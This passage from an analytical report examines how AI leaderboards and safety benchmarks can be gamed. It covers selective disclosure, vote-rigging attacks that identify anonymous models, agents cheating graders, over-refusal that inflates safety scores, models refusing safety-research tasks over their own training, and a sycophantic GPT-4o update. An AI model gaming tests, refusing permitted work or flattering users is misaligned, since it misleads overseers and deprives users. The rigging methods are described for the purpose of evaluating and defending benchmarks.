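Meta's gain is unknown because the private scores have not been released, so Singh and colleagues simulated the effect. One of the paper's summary boxes gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text and the appendix give about 50 points from 20. The lower figure is easier to believe because, by the arithmetic above, it requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27, while the higher figure requires 65.

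They also ran two small experiments on the real site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Identical copies can easily score 17 points apart by chance, since the error ranges are about 20 points either way. But a developer who is free to publish only the higher score would gain four places from that chance difference.

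### Access to the questions

Private variants also give a developer more data, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers receives the visitor's question whenever that model takes part in a vote. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Part of the gap arose because Arena showed some models more often than others. The highest share of a day's votes in which a single model appeared was 34% for OpenAI and Google, and 3.3% for Reka, a small company.

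Past questions are useful to developers because visitors ask some of them again. Of the questions Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% were asked again word for word in January.

To see what a developer could gain from this, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They compared each copy with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena, and another AI model judged the answers.

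| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted to one particular test. They may be right, but MMLU is a weak control. Practice at answering visitors' questions is unlikely to teach a model more facts, and people who ask similar questions might well find the retrained model more helpful. A second set of open-ended questions, from people who don't use Arena, would have better shown whether the model had overfit or become more helpful.

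Arena objected that ArenaHard isn't Arena, since it has fixed questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. Goodhart's law applies here too, because that correlation comes from models that nobody had trained to raise their scores, and it may not hold for a model trained to do so. Such training would probably raise a model's score on the live site, but by an unknown amount.

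The paper's other complaint is about reliability. Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, dropping one model halfway through, as the mix of questions changed, reordered the whole table.

### Arena's reply

In its point-by-point response, Arena estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The table above gives 14 points for 50 identical models, and a formula in the paper gives an upper limit of about 18. The two sides therefore differ by only a few points on identical models.

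The real disagreement is about variants that differ from one another. Singh and colleagues consider identical variants unrealistic, since developers test versions that behave differently. Arena replies that a good benchmark should help a developer find its best version.

Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The variance of the observed scores is then 20² + 6.3², or about 440, of which 400 comes from real differences and the rest from sampling error. The best of 27 variants would lead the average variant by about 42 points, and on average 38 of those points would be real, so Arena is right that most of such a lead isn't due to chance. But the developer selected that variant for pleasing Arena's voters, and the 38 points measure only how much more it pleases them. A regulator would be mistaken to treat them as evidence of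 accuracy or safety.

Arena also says that the error shrinks as new people vote on the released model. If the earlier votes still count, a score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes will be 6.6 points too high after 2,000 more. That largely answers the complaint for a model that stays on the site for months, though the developer can still quote the first score in its launch announcement.

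On fairness, Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025. It also disputed the claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and said the true share was 40.9%. The two sides seem to have defined "open" differently, since the paper's current figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%. But even under the same rules, small labs will use private testing less if they don't know about it or have only one variant to test.

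Singh and colleagues proposed five changes. Arena's website policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, clearly adopts only the last one listed here.

| Proposed remedy | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, with no retraction | Results for unreleased models go privately to the developer, who can withdraw a model during testing |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No fixed number; developers may test several, within system limits |
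| Retire the same share of weak models from the proprietary, open-weight and open-source groups | No quota; Arena may retire models that are outdated, unavailable or beaten on both price and quality |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal odds for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

If a model's votes date from before its release, Arena also marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), in the April version of the policy, required developers who release a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public version would be identical. Arena now shows the range of ranks consistent with the error in each model's score. This helps readers see ordinary noise, but it doesn't correct for selection, because the range is centred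 on the score the developer chose to publish.

Arena hasn't adopted either of the remedies aimed most directly at selective disclosure, which are publishing every score and capping the number of variants. An agency with the power to compel information could demand the private scores and the number of variants tested from Arena or the developers, without needing Arena's agreement. Because the public can't do this, selective disclosure does much more damage when a leaderboard replaces regulation than when it informs it.

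### Rigged votes

Outsiders can also distort a voting leaderboard if they can tell which anonymous model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that identifying the model is easy. The researchers collected repeated answers from 22 models and trained simple software to recognise one model's answers by their wording. With well-chosen questions, the software was right more than 95% of the time.

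They then used an offline copy of Arena to estimate how many dishonest votes would change the ranking. Moving a Gemini model from second place to first took about 700 votes, and moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took about 3,100. The attacker votes only when the favoured model appears, so these changes required about 45,000 and 206,000 questions respectively.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an attacker to waste fewer questions when promoting a model. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can also help the promoted model, for instance by lowering a rival just above it. The attacker identifies both models in every matchup and votes whichever way helps most. In simulations built on 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes improved a model's rank.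 In one run, a small Microsoft model rose 15 places, compared with one place under normal voting.

Neither team tampered with the real leaderboard, and Arena told the first team that it knew of no actual attempts. Arena already limited how fast anyone could vote and screened for bots, and it worked with the researchers on adding logins and stronger checks. These measures make an attack more expensive but don't rule it out. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) found that image rankings have the same weakness. Five sample images from each of 22 models were enough to identify the source of a new image about 85% of the time, for roughly $5.40 per image.

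Automated safety tests don't use votes, so developers can't raise a score by posing as voters. Gray Swan's public competitions are more exposed because members of the public supply the attacks. The models' names are hidden, but someone who recognised a model could send it weak attacks to lower its failure rate, or save their best attacks for a competitor's model. The prizes for successful attacks discourage the first tactic but not the second.

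### Scores that agents earn without doing the work

Sometimes the model itself games the benchmark, and its developer may not know. An agent that cheats can get full marks from a grader that checks only the final result. Kouremetis's experiment showed that the cheating rate depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. If a benchmark counted cheating runs as successes, rewording the instructions could change its scores substantially without any change in the models' abilities.

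An inflated capability score may do little harm under a law that imposes extra duties on developers of capable models, because the error makes oversight stricter. Inflation is more harmful when the score measures a protective task, such as repairing security flaws. A hospital that bought an agent for its high score on that task would be left with unrepaired flaws if the agent had only learned to make the checker report success.

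Badly designed scoring rules can also reward the wrong behaviour even when no developer cheats. In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of agents that draws on people's real working sessions. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, one measure checked whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user's correction. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to pass, and one that got things right the first time earned nothing. Arena changed the rule on 30 September. On 12 October it corrected a similar fault in a measure of how quickly agents recovered from command-line errors, which had given no credit to agents that made none. Neither entry reports that a developer exploited the rule, but tuning a model for these scores would have trained it to make mistakes and then fix them.

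Between those two corrections, Arena launched an Alignment Index based on similar sessions. It tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims that a job is finished. An agent that attempts nothing avoids both, so any index of failures will favour idle agents unless it also counts unfinished work.

### Refusing as a shortcut

Developers can easily raise a model's safety score through over-refusal, which means making the model turn down harmless requests as well as harmful ones. If a safety test is made up entirely of harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. This doesn't work on capability tests, such as mathematics tests, because a model earns no marks for refusing to answer.

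Suppose a filter rates how dangerous each request looks and blocks those above a cut-off. At one setting, it blocks 80% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The developer then lowers the cut-off, and the filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. The safety score has risen by 15 points, but the filter is no better at telling the two apart.

Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If the rule exists to keep weapons instructions from getting out, the stricter setting does block more of them, though it also leaves chemists' and nurses' questions unanswered. If buyers take the score as a sign of well-made safeguards, it misleads them. A developer could also train the model to refuse only requests that resemble the test items, which would provide almost no protection while annoying few customers.

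Direct evidence that developers do either of these things to climb a leaderboard is lacking. In the Systemic Risk Index, Anthropic's models are the safest overall and the least willing to answer legitimate security questions, which fits a trade-off but also fits a company that is simply cautious. AISI ran into a related problem when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage, but Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused some of the tasks, citing concerns such as the direction of the research or their involvement in their own training. A model can't sabotage a task it refuses, so the test can't show what these models would have done had they accepted. AISI reported the refusals separately, so readers can take them into account, which a single percentage would not have allowed.

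For now, customers discourage over-refusal somewhat, because they can leave a model that won't answer them. A law that fined developers for low safety scores and ignored harmless requests that were refused would encourage it. The obvious remedy is to test both harmless and harmful requests and set a limit for each. In the example above, a 5% limit on refusals of harmless requests would have blocked the stricter setting.

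Other shortcuts are harder to use on safety leaderboards. FAR.AI and Gray Swan decide which released models to test, so a developer can't enter 27 variants and withhold 26 of the results. Attackers can also invent new methods, which makes their attacks harder to prepare for than a fixed set of mathematics problems. Developers try to make their systems look safer than they are, so a bad score remains informative even if every developer is trying to game the leaderboard.

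A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which scores 24 models on 904 scenarios and publishes a leaderboard, cites earlier research showing that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability. Presenting such gains as progress on safety is called "safetywashing". A company can do this without intending to deceive, because it may sincerely believe that a more capable model with higher safety scores is safer.

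The same paper covers 37 behaviours, from honesty to accepting correction, and finds that a single general factor explains much of the variation among models. A regulator could therefore save a great deal of money by testing three or four behaviours and inferring the rest. But developers who knew which behaviours were tested would have a reason to work on those alone, and the correlation that justified the inference could disappear.

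## Keeping the test questions secret

Most ways of gaming a test depend on knowing roughly what is in it, so many testers hide their questions. A model can score much higher on questions it has already seen. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an informal check of OpenAI's GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model solved ten out of ten older problems, which it had probably seen in training, and none of ten recent ones.

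The third premise also requires that a developer who thinks its score is wrong can challenge the test, which secrecy makes harder.

### How questions get out

The simplest way for test questions to leak is through publication. Once they are on the web, they end up in the text that developers collect for training, often without anyone at the company noticing. Many popular tests never had secret questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that the questions in the MATH benchmark came from American mathematics contests on the web, and those in MMLU came from practice tests for graduate school and medical licensing exams.

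Unpublished questions leak too, because a tester has to send each one to the model. A developer that hosts its own model can keep every question it receives, including those from visitors to Arena. Scale AI, which sells training data, also runs SEAL, a leaderboard with secret questions, and responds to this problem by blocking models that may have already seen them. Some developers offer access without logging, but the tester has to take their word for it. A commenter under the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* mentions such an option at OpenAI.

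Logging matters more for safety tests than for mathematics tests. A logged mathematics problem doesn't include its solution, but the right response to a test made up of harmful requests is nearly always to refuse, so a developer can train on the requests alone. When FAR.AI tested commercial models, the companies serving them presumably received its attacks as well as its requests. A developer that studies those attacks may build better safeguards, which would be welcome, but the attacks are then no longer a fair test of its next model.

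A developer can also get the questions by agreement, for instance by paying for them, as OpenAI did with the FrontierMath benchmark. Even a developer that never sees the questions can learn about the answers from its scores.

### Working out the answers from the scores

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions. A contestant who can't read the questions submits 100 answer sheets filled in at random and gets a score for each.

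A random sheet gets 500 answers right on average, but individual scores differ from 500 by an average of 12.6. The contestant keeps the sheets that scored above 500 and swaps yes and no throughout the sheets that scored below it, so a score of 490 becomes 510. Each of the 100 sheets now has about a 51.3% chance of being right on any particular question.

That is a tiny advantage, but the contestant has 100 sheets and can submit the majority answer to each question. The number of correct votes on a question averages 51.3, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right about 60% of the time and the contestant scores about 600 out of 1,000. The same method would score 500 on a fresh set of questions.

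| Random sheets submitted | Expected final score, 1,000 questions | Expected final score, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 51% |
| 100 | 60% | 53% |
| 400 | 69% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 60% |

A more methodical cheat could change one answer at a time and check whether the score rose, which would give the complete answer key after about 1,000 submissions. Rounding scores to whole percentages would mostly stop that, since one answer is worth only a tenth of a percentage point. It wouldn't stop cheating with random answer sheets, because their scores usually differ from 50% by more than the rounding error.

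Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analysed a version of this attack that throws away the low-scoring sheets instead of inverting them. With 100 sheets, that version would score about 57%. They had in mind Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, which limited how often people could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places. They showed that the attack works even if the rounding error is as large as 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. For 1,000 questions that is about 3 percentage points, so Kaggle's much finer rounding gave no protection against it.

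### What the Ladder withholds

Blum and Hardt's remedy is an algorithm called the Ladder, which compares each new submission's score with the contestant's previous best. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. With a margin of 2 points and a previous best of 80, a contestant sees 80 again whether the new submission scores 81 or 40.

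For the attack to work, the contestant needs to know which random answer sheets scored slightly above half, but the Ladder hides nearly all of those results. Each time a lucky sheet does raise the best score, the next one has to score even higher.

Blum and Hardt define a leaderboard's error as the largest gap at any point in the contest between the best displayed score and the true quality of the best submission so far. The two designs compare as follows for k submissions and n hidden questions.

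| Leaderboard | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | An attacker can make it at least of order √(k/n) |
| Ladder | With high probability, at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever the contestant does |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so they describe how the error grows but not its size in points. On an ordinary leaderboard, a hundred times as many submissions can produce ten times the error. On the Ladder with 1,000 questions, the same increase, from 100 submissions to 10,000, raises the limit on the error by only about 12%. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can get the error below the order of √(log k/n).

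The protection requires a lot of questions. The Ladder's error limit shrinks with the cube root of the number of questions, so halving it takes roughly eight times as many. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents a randomised version that needs a little under six times as many. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when contestants have several accounts, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

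Blum and Hardt simulated both designs with 4,000 hidden answers. The ordinary leaderboard's error grew rapidly as the attack went on, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected by chance. They then used the Ladder to re-score 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest. The ranking hardly changed, so honest contestants would have lost little.

A safety leaderboard couldn't simply copy this. In a contest, only a team's best entry counts. If an update made a model less safe, the Ladder would go on showing the old, better score, hiding the kind of change a regulator most needs to know about. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a related approach that may fit better. All results pass through an algorithm that limits how much they can reveal about any single test item, and the approach isn't limited to reporting improvements.

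### How much repeated scoring matters in practice

The theory describes the worst case, and real contestants seem to behave much better. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public rankings of more than a hundred Kaggle contests, which contestants could check repeatedly, with final rankings based on questions scored only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This may be because, as Blum and Hardt had suggested, an analyst who uses the score only to check whether the latest attempt clearly beats the last one is in effect running the Ladder voluntarily.

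This result may also not apply to regulation because Kaggle's prizes depended on the final ranking. A contestant gained nothing by inflating the public score, but a developer would if its right to sell a model depended on that score. The lesson from Kaggle is probably that a test needs questions in reserve. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends keeping such a reserve and basing the final score only on questions that have never produced any feedback. A continuously updated leaderboard has no final round, so its operator would have to keep writing new reserve questions.

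For now, repeated scoring probably reveals less about a safety leaderboard's test questions than the other leaks do. FAR.AI and Gray Swan publish scores for released models, so a developer gets perhaps a few dozen results a year and has to release a new model for each one. Repeated scoring would reveal more if an operator let developers privately test many unreleased versions, as Arena does.

### The case against private curators

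Bansal and Maini accept that secret questions reduce contamination, but they are concerned about who keeps the questions. Scale AI ranks models from OpenAI and Cohere, which it also lists as customers. A company in that position has a motive to write tests that suit its clients, and outsiders can't tell whether it has done so without seeing the questions.

Evaluations could be biased even if everyone acts in good faith. The people who write training examples for a client may also judge the client's model, and they will tend to prefer answers that resemble their own. To estimate the effect, Bansal and Maini simulated two companies, using GPT-4o as the staff of one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the staff of the other. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers, had both copies respond to 805 new queries,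 and asked both GPT-4o and Claude which response was better.

| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

The winner depended on the judge. On Arena's scale, the model trained on GPT-4o's answers would have scored 1,003 with one judge and 959 with the other.

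The experiment shows that the choice of judge matters, but it can't show which judge was biased. Bansal and Maini report a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the two judges may differ. But both figures come from the same difference of 93 verdicts, divided by different totals, so comparing them means very little. The set-up is also more extreme than most real ones, because a single AI model stood in for each company's entire staff, as both trainer and judge. Bansal and Maini say they don't see this effect in SEAL's actual rankings.

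Their worry is still serious, especially for secret tests, because only the curator can repeat the test with a different judge to find the bias. If the questions were public, a sceptic could do this within a day. Bansal and Maini want evaluators to publicly disclose their financial interests, and want different organisations to do the training and the testing.

### What to hide and what to publish

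Truong and colleagues think a benchmark can be partly secret and partly open, and they recommend hiding its content and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking answers and the method of combining marks into a score. The design is the property the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that the score measures it.

One proposed model is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. NIST's face recognition tests, which use hidden data, come fairly close to this, but most AI leaderboards don't.

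| Leaderboard | Content | Design | Main weakness, according to Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford University) | Almost all public | Public | Developers can train on the questions |
| SEAL (Scale AI) | Secret | Partly public | Nobody outside can reproduce the results, and the company also sells training data |
| Arena | New questions from visitors, with a known scoring formula | Largely public | Developers can optimise for the formula, and some get more data than others |

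Because hiding the questions once isn't enough, Truong and colleagues want curators to rotate them, generate new ones and limit how often any developer encounters the same question. They also draw on economic theory to argue for secrecy. In one model they review, a person who doesn't know how an evaluator will weigh several measures has to work on all of them. But in other models, secrecy makes the evaluation less accurate or gives an advantage to groups who pool their results to work out what the test contains.

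Two parts of the proposal fit regulation badly. First, Truong and colleagues would hide scoring thresholds along with the questions. A leaderboard can do that, but a law can't reasonably penalise a company for missing a pass mark the company was never told. Second, publishing a test's design is most useful when there is good evidence to publish with it. The College Board can compare SAT scores with students' grades a few years later, but nobody has comparable evidence that a safety score predicts harm. A safety leaderboard that followed the proposal would therefore mainly show that this evidence is missing.

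### When a hidden test makes the score less accurate

A secret set of test questions can mislead even if nobody leaks it and nobody is biased. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, several kinds of funder, a regulator, a test operator and news media. Over 40 rounds, the developers decided how to spend their budgets, the operator published scores on up to 13 benchmarks, and customers chose products. Language models made the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules did in others.

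For each benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between a developer's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that test. They then compared the gaps when every benchmark was public with the gaps when every benchmark was private. In the runs with language models, keeping the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on ten of the 13 and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the runs with fixed rules, it narrowed the gap on nine.

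In the simulation, scores were higher on the private version of the clinical benchmark, though customers got the same product. The benchmark mostly rewards medical knowledge, but developers had put more effort into general reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded that more. The private version gave slightly less weight to knowledge and slightly more to reasoning, so scores rose.

A simulation like this can show that an effect follows from certain assumptions and which of them it depends on, but not how common the effect is. The crucial assumption here is that private questions reward a somewhat different mix of skills from public ones. When Dave and colleagues gave the private tests the same mix as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. They reproduced over 90% of the effect by taking developers' skills at the end of the rule-based runs and changing only the scoring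 weights. They chose the weights themselves and didn't check whether any real private test differs from its public counterpart in this way. Adding a test of specialist knowledge to the starting set stopped the clinical and legal gaps from widening in the rule-based runs.

So a regulator can't conclude anything about real leaderboards from the "ten out of 13" figure. But the mechanism does suggest an easy precaution. Before a secret set of questions replaces a public one, somebody should run models on both and look for differences that contamination can't explain.

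### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability rather than safety, is the best-documented case of a developer having inside access to a secret test. The research group Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 as a set of very hard unpublished problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had solved about 25% of the problems in OpenAI's own testing. The same day, Epoch released a new version of its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. The mathematicians who wrote the problems were under strict confidentiality instructions, and many had not known that OpenAI was involved.

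*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out Epoch AI's terms with OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the statements and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems for which it would get only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

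Other details are less clear. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material for training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. He also wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who funded the work. Epoch later said the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, though it needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. Besiroglu referred to the held-out problems as if they existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician said the team was still developing them. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Paul Romer objected that a set whose problem statements OpenAI could read was not a test on unseen problems.

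None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and a later result is weak evidence that it did not. For the hardest tier, Epoch withheld both the statements and solutions of 20 of the 48 private problems, while OpenAI had the other 28. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 withheld ones. It therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the others, whereas contamination would produce the opposite pattern. Eight problems are too few to be conclusive, but the comparison was possible only because Epoch had withheld some problems completely.

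A company that has a test's problems can benefit without training on them. It can run the test on every experimental version of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. Competitors without the problems can't do that, and an agreement not to train on them doesn't obviously forbid it.

The benchmark's most serious known fault was errors in the problems themselves, which had nothing to do with OpenAI's access. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final figure at 42%, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, yet the errors had remained for up to a year and a half. Apart from Epoch and the problem writers, only OpenAI could have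 looked for them, and only in its own part of the set.

### Penalising a company on a secret test

Suppose a law says that a model may answer at most 5% of harmful requests, and one company's model actually answers 4%. The tester runs 1,000 secret requests and marks the answers with software that makes mistakes at the rates FAR.AI found in its own graders. The software would catch about 31 of the 40 harmful answers and wrongly flag about 22 harmless ones. The model's official score would be 5.3%, so the company would wrongly be found in breach.

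The company can find the mistake only by reading the answers that counted against it, and those answers make little sense without the questions. An agency that refused to show the questions would be asking the company to pay a fine it couldn't check. Courts in many countries would be reluctant to uphold such a fine.

The agency would lose less by disclosure than it might seem. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it has already received the questions and may have kept them, so disclosure would mainly reveal which ones were part of the test and how the software marked the answers. The agency also needs to show only the questions that the company disputes, here 53 out of 1,000, and the tester can then retire them. If a model failed half the test, a dispute could require disclosing many more questions, but the company would also be much less likely to have a good case.

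Replacing the questions regularly makes this kind of disclosure more practical, because the tester plans to retire them anyway. But writing good replacements is expensive. A commenter on the FrontierMath post, citing Epoch's job advertisements, put the fee at $300 to $1,000 per problem, so 300 new ones would cost $90,000 to $300,000, not counting the cost of checking them. New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so the tester has to reuse some old questions to keep scores comparable over time.

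Under delayed release, the tester publishes each batch of questions after retiring it, which would let everyone check the test, not only the company concerned. For a company facing a fine, publication may come a year too late, unless the agency suspends the penalty in the meantime. Some retired questions should also stay secret, such as requests and attacks that reliably extract weapons instructions from models still in use.

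A neutral expert could inspect the disputed items in confidence and report on whether the questions and marking were sound. Courts already handle trade secrets in roughly this way. Relying too much on the expert would be risky, since expert review missed errors in FrontierMath's problems. But an inspector who looks only at disputed items, and already has the company's objections, has an easier job than a reviewer who must approve hundreds of problems in advance.

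In a secure computing environment, the model and the test questions both go into a closed system that neither side can copy from, and only the results come out. This stops the developer from logging the questions and means the developer can submit a model without handing it over permanently. The closed system doesn't show whether the questions are sound or fix faulty marking software.

A company can appeal a result without seeing the original questions by asking for a second test, with new questions written to the same published specification, ideally by a different tester. The retest would expose bad luck and badly written questions, but not a fault in the specification or in marking software that both testers share. It also gives the company another chance to pass by luck. With perfect marking, a model that truly answers 6% of harmful requests has about a 10% chance of scoring under a 5%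 limit on a test of 1,000 questions. If the company can appeal and the second result replaces the first, that chance rises to nearly 20%. The agency can avoid most of this increase by combining the two results instead of letting the company keep the better one.

Retests and confidential inspection make up for each other's weaknesses fairly well, and an agency with legal powers could require both. Private leaderboards don't have to offer either, though good ones probably should.

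An agency can avoid most of the conflict if it uses a bad score only as a reason to investigate and bases any penalty on evidence it can disclose. The company can contest that evidence without seeing the leaderboard's questions, which stay secret for testing the next model.

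## Whether the system tested is the system people use

A score from a fair and secret test applies only to the system tested, so the fourth premise is that people use that same system. The premise fails if the developer changes the product after the test or gives testers a version that customers never get. It also fails if an unchanged product behaves differently when it detects a test. Good version records help when the product changes, but not when it detects tests.

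### What can change behind one name

A developer can alter any part of a deployed system without renaming it.

| Part | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Further training to refuse a new kind of request |
| Instructions | A rewritten hidden message about how to treat users |
| Filters | A lower cut-off for blocking questions about biology |
| Tools | Permission to send email or run code |
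| Routing | Sending easy questions to a cheaper model |
| Computing settings | Rounding the weights to save memory, or allowing less time for reasoning |

Changing only a model's safeguards can move it from one end of a safety scale to the other. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants of one OpenAI model that differed in their safeguards. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every request. With the full production safeguards on, every variant refused every request. A leaderboard could therefore have accurately reported a refusal rate near zero or of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, depending on the variant and safeguards tested.

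Developers often deliberately test models without some of their safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for an earlier model, gives results for difficult requests without the outer safeguards, because OpenAI wants the underlying model to behave well on its own. That is sensible engineering, but a regulator can't use the results to determine how often ChatGPT gives a harmful answer.

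### The Llama 4 that people couldn't download

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. The score belonged to a different version, customised for voters, which Meta's announcement called an "experimental chat version". The model people could download ranked 32nd when Arena added it a few days later.

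Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it published more than 2,000 of the matchups so that people could read the answers. Meta had disclosed the difference, so its claim wasn't strictly false, but a buyer who looked only at the ranking would have expected a much better product. Outsiders could spot the mismatch quickly because they had the released model and could compare its answers with those on the site. If a company ranked one version of a closed model and sold another, outsiders would have a harder time proving it. The written confirmation that Arena later required relies on developers' honesty.

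### Detecting silent changes

Researchers have looked for unannounced changes by giving a service the same inputs at different times. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the 2020 and 2021 results of commercial services for tasks such as speech and image recognition, and found significant changes in 12 of 36 cases. Some of the services had become worse.

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of programming answers that ran as supplied fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the programming drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, which a person can easily delete, though many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less able. Repeating a test can reveal a change in behaviour, but someone then has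 to read the answers to find out whether the change matters.

Open-weight models are easier to check because an auditor can run the original. In *Model Equality Testing*, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared answers from companies selling access to Llama models with answers from the weights Meta published. A statistical test showed that 11 of 31 services produced a different mix of answers from the original. Resellers may also pass customers' questions to a cheaper model than the one they advertise. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for detecting this.

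With a closed model, an auditor can only compare the service with its own past. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) does this with the probabilities a model calculates for each possible next word or part of a word, which some services report on request. These probabilities vary slightly between runs even when nothing has changed, so the researchers use simple statistics to separate real changes from noise. Their method can detect a single step of further training, but only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the access an ordinary customer has, and aims to keep the cost low enough for widespread monitoring.

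These methods can show that a system has changed, but not whether it has become more dangerous. If they detect a change, that is a reason to repeat the safety tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that third parties leave most model services unmonitored, so few of them would currently notice a change.

### Updates that went wrong

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. In early May it explained that the update had done well in automated tests and that a small group of users had liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality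 and helpfulness in a year, all under the same name.

In August and September 2025, a routing fault sent some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Two other faults damaged some answers during the same period. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline that users were complaining about.

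Neither company seems to have meant to mislead anyone, and users noticed both problems before the companies understood them. A leaderboard that had tested either product in the previous month would have kept displaying the old score. A retest might not have helped much, because it would have caught GPT-4o's flattery only if the operator had thought to test for it, and it could easily have missed a fault that affected one request in a hundred.

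### Four models in July, and their successors

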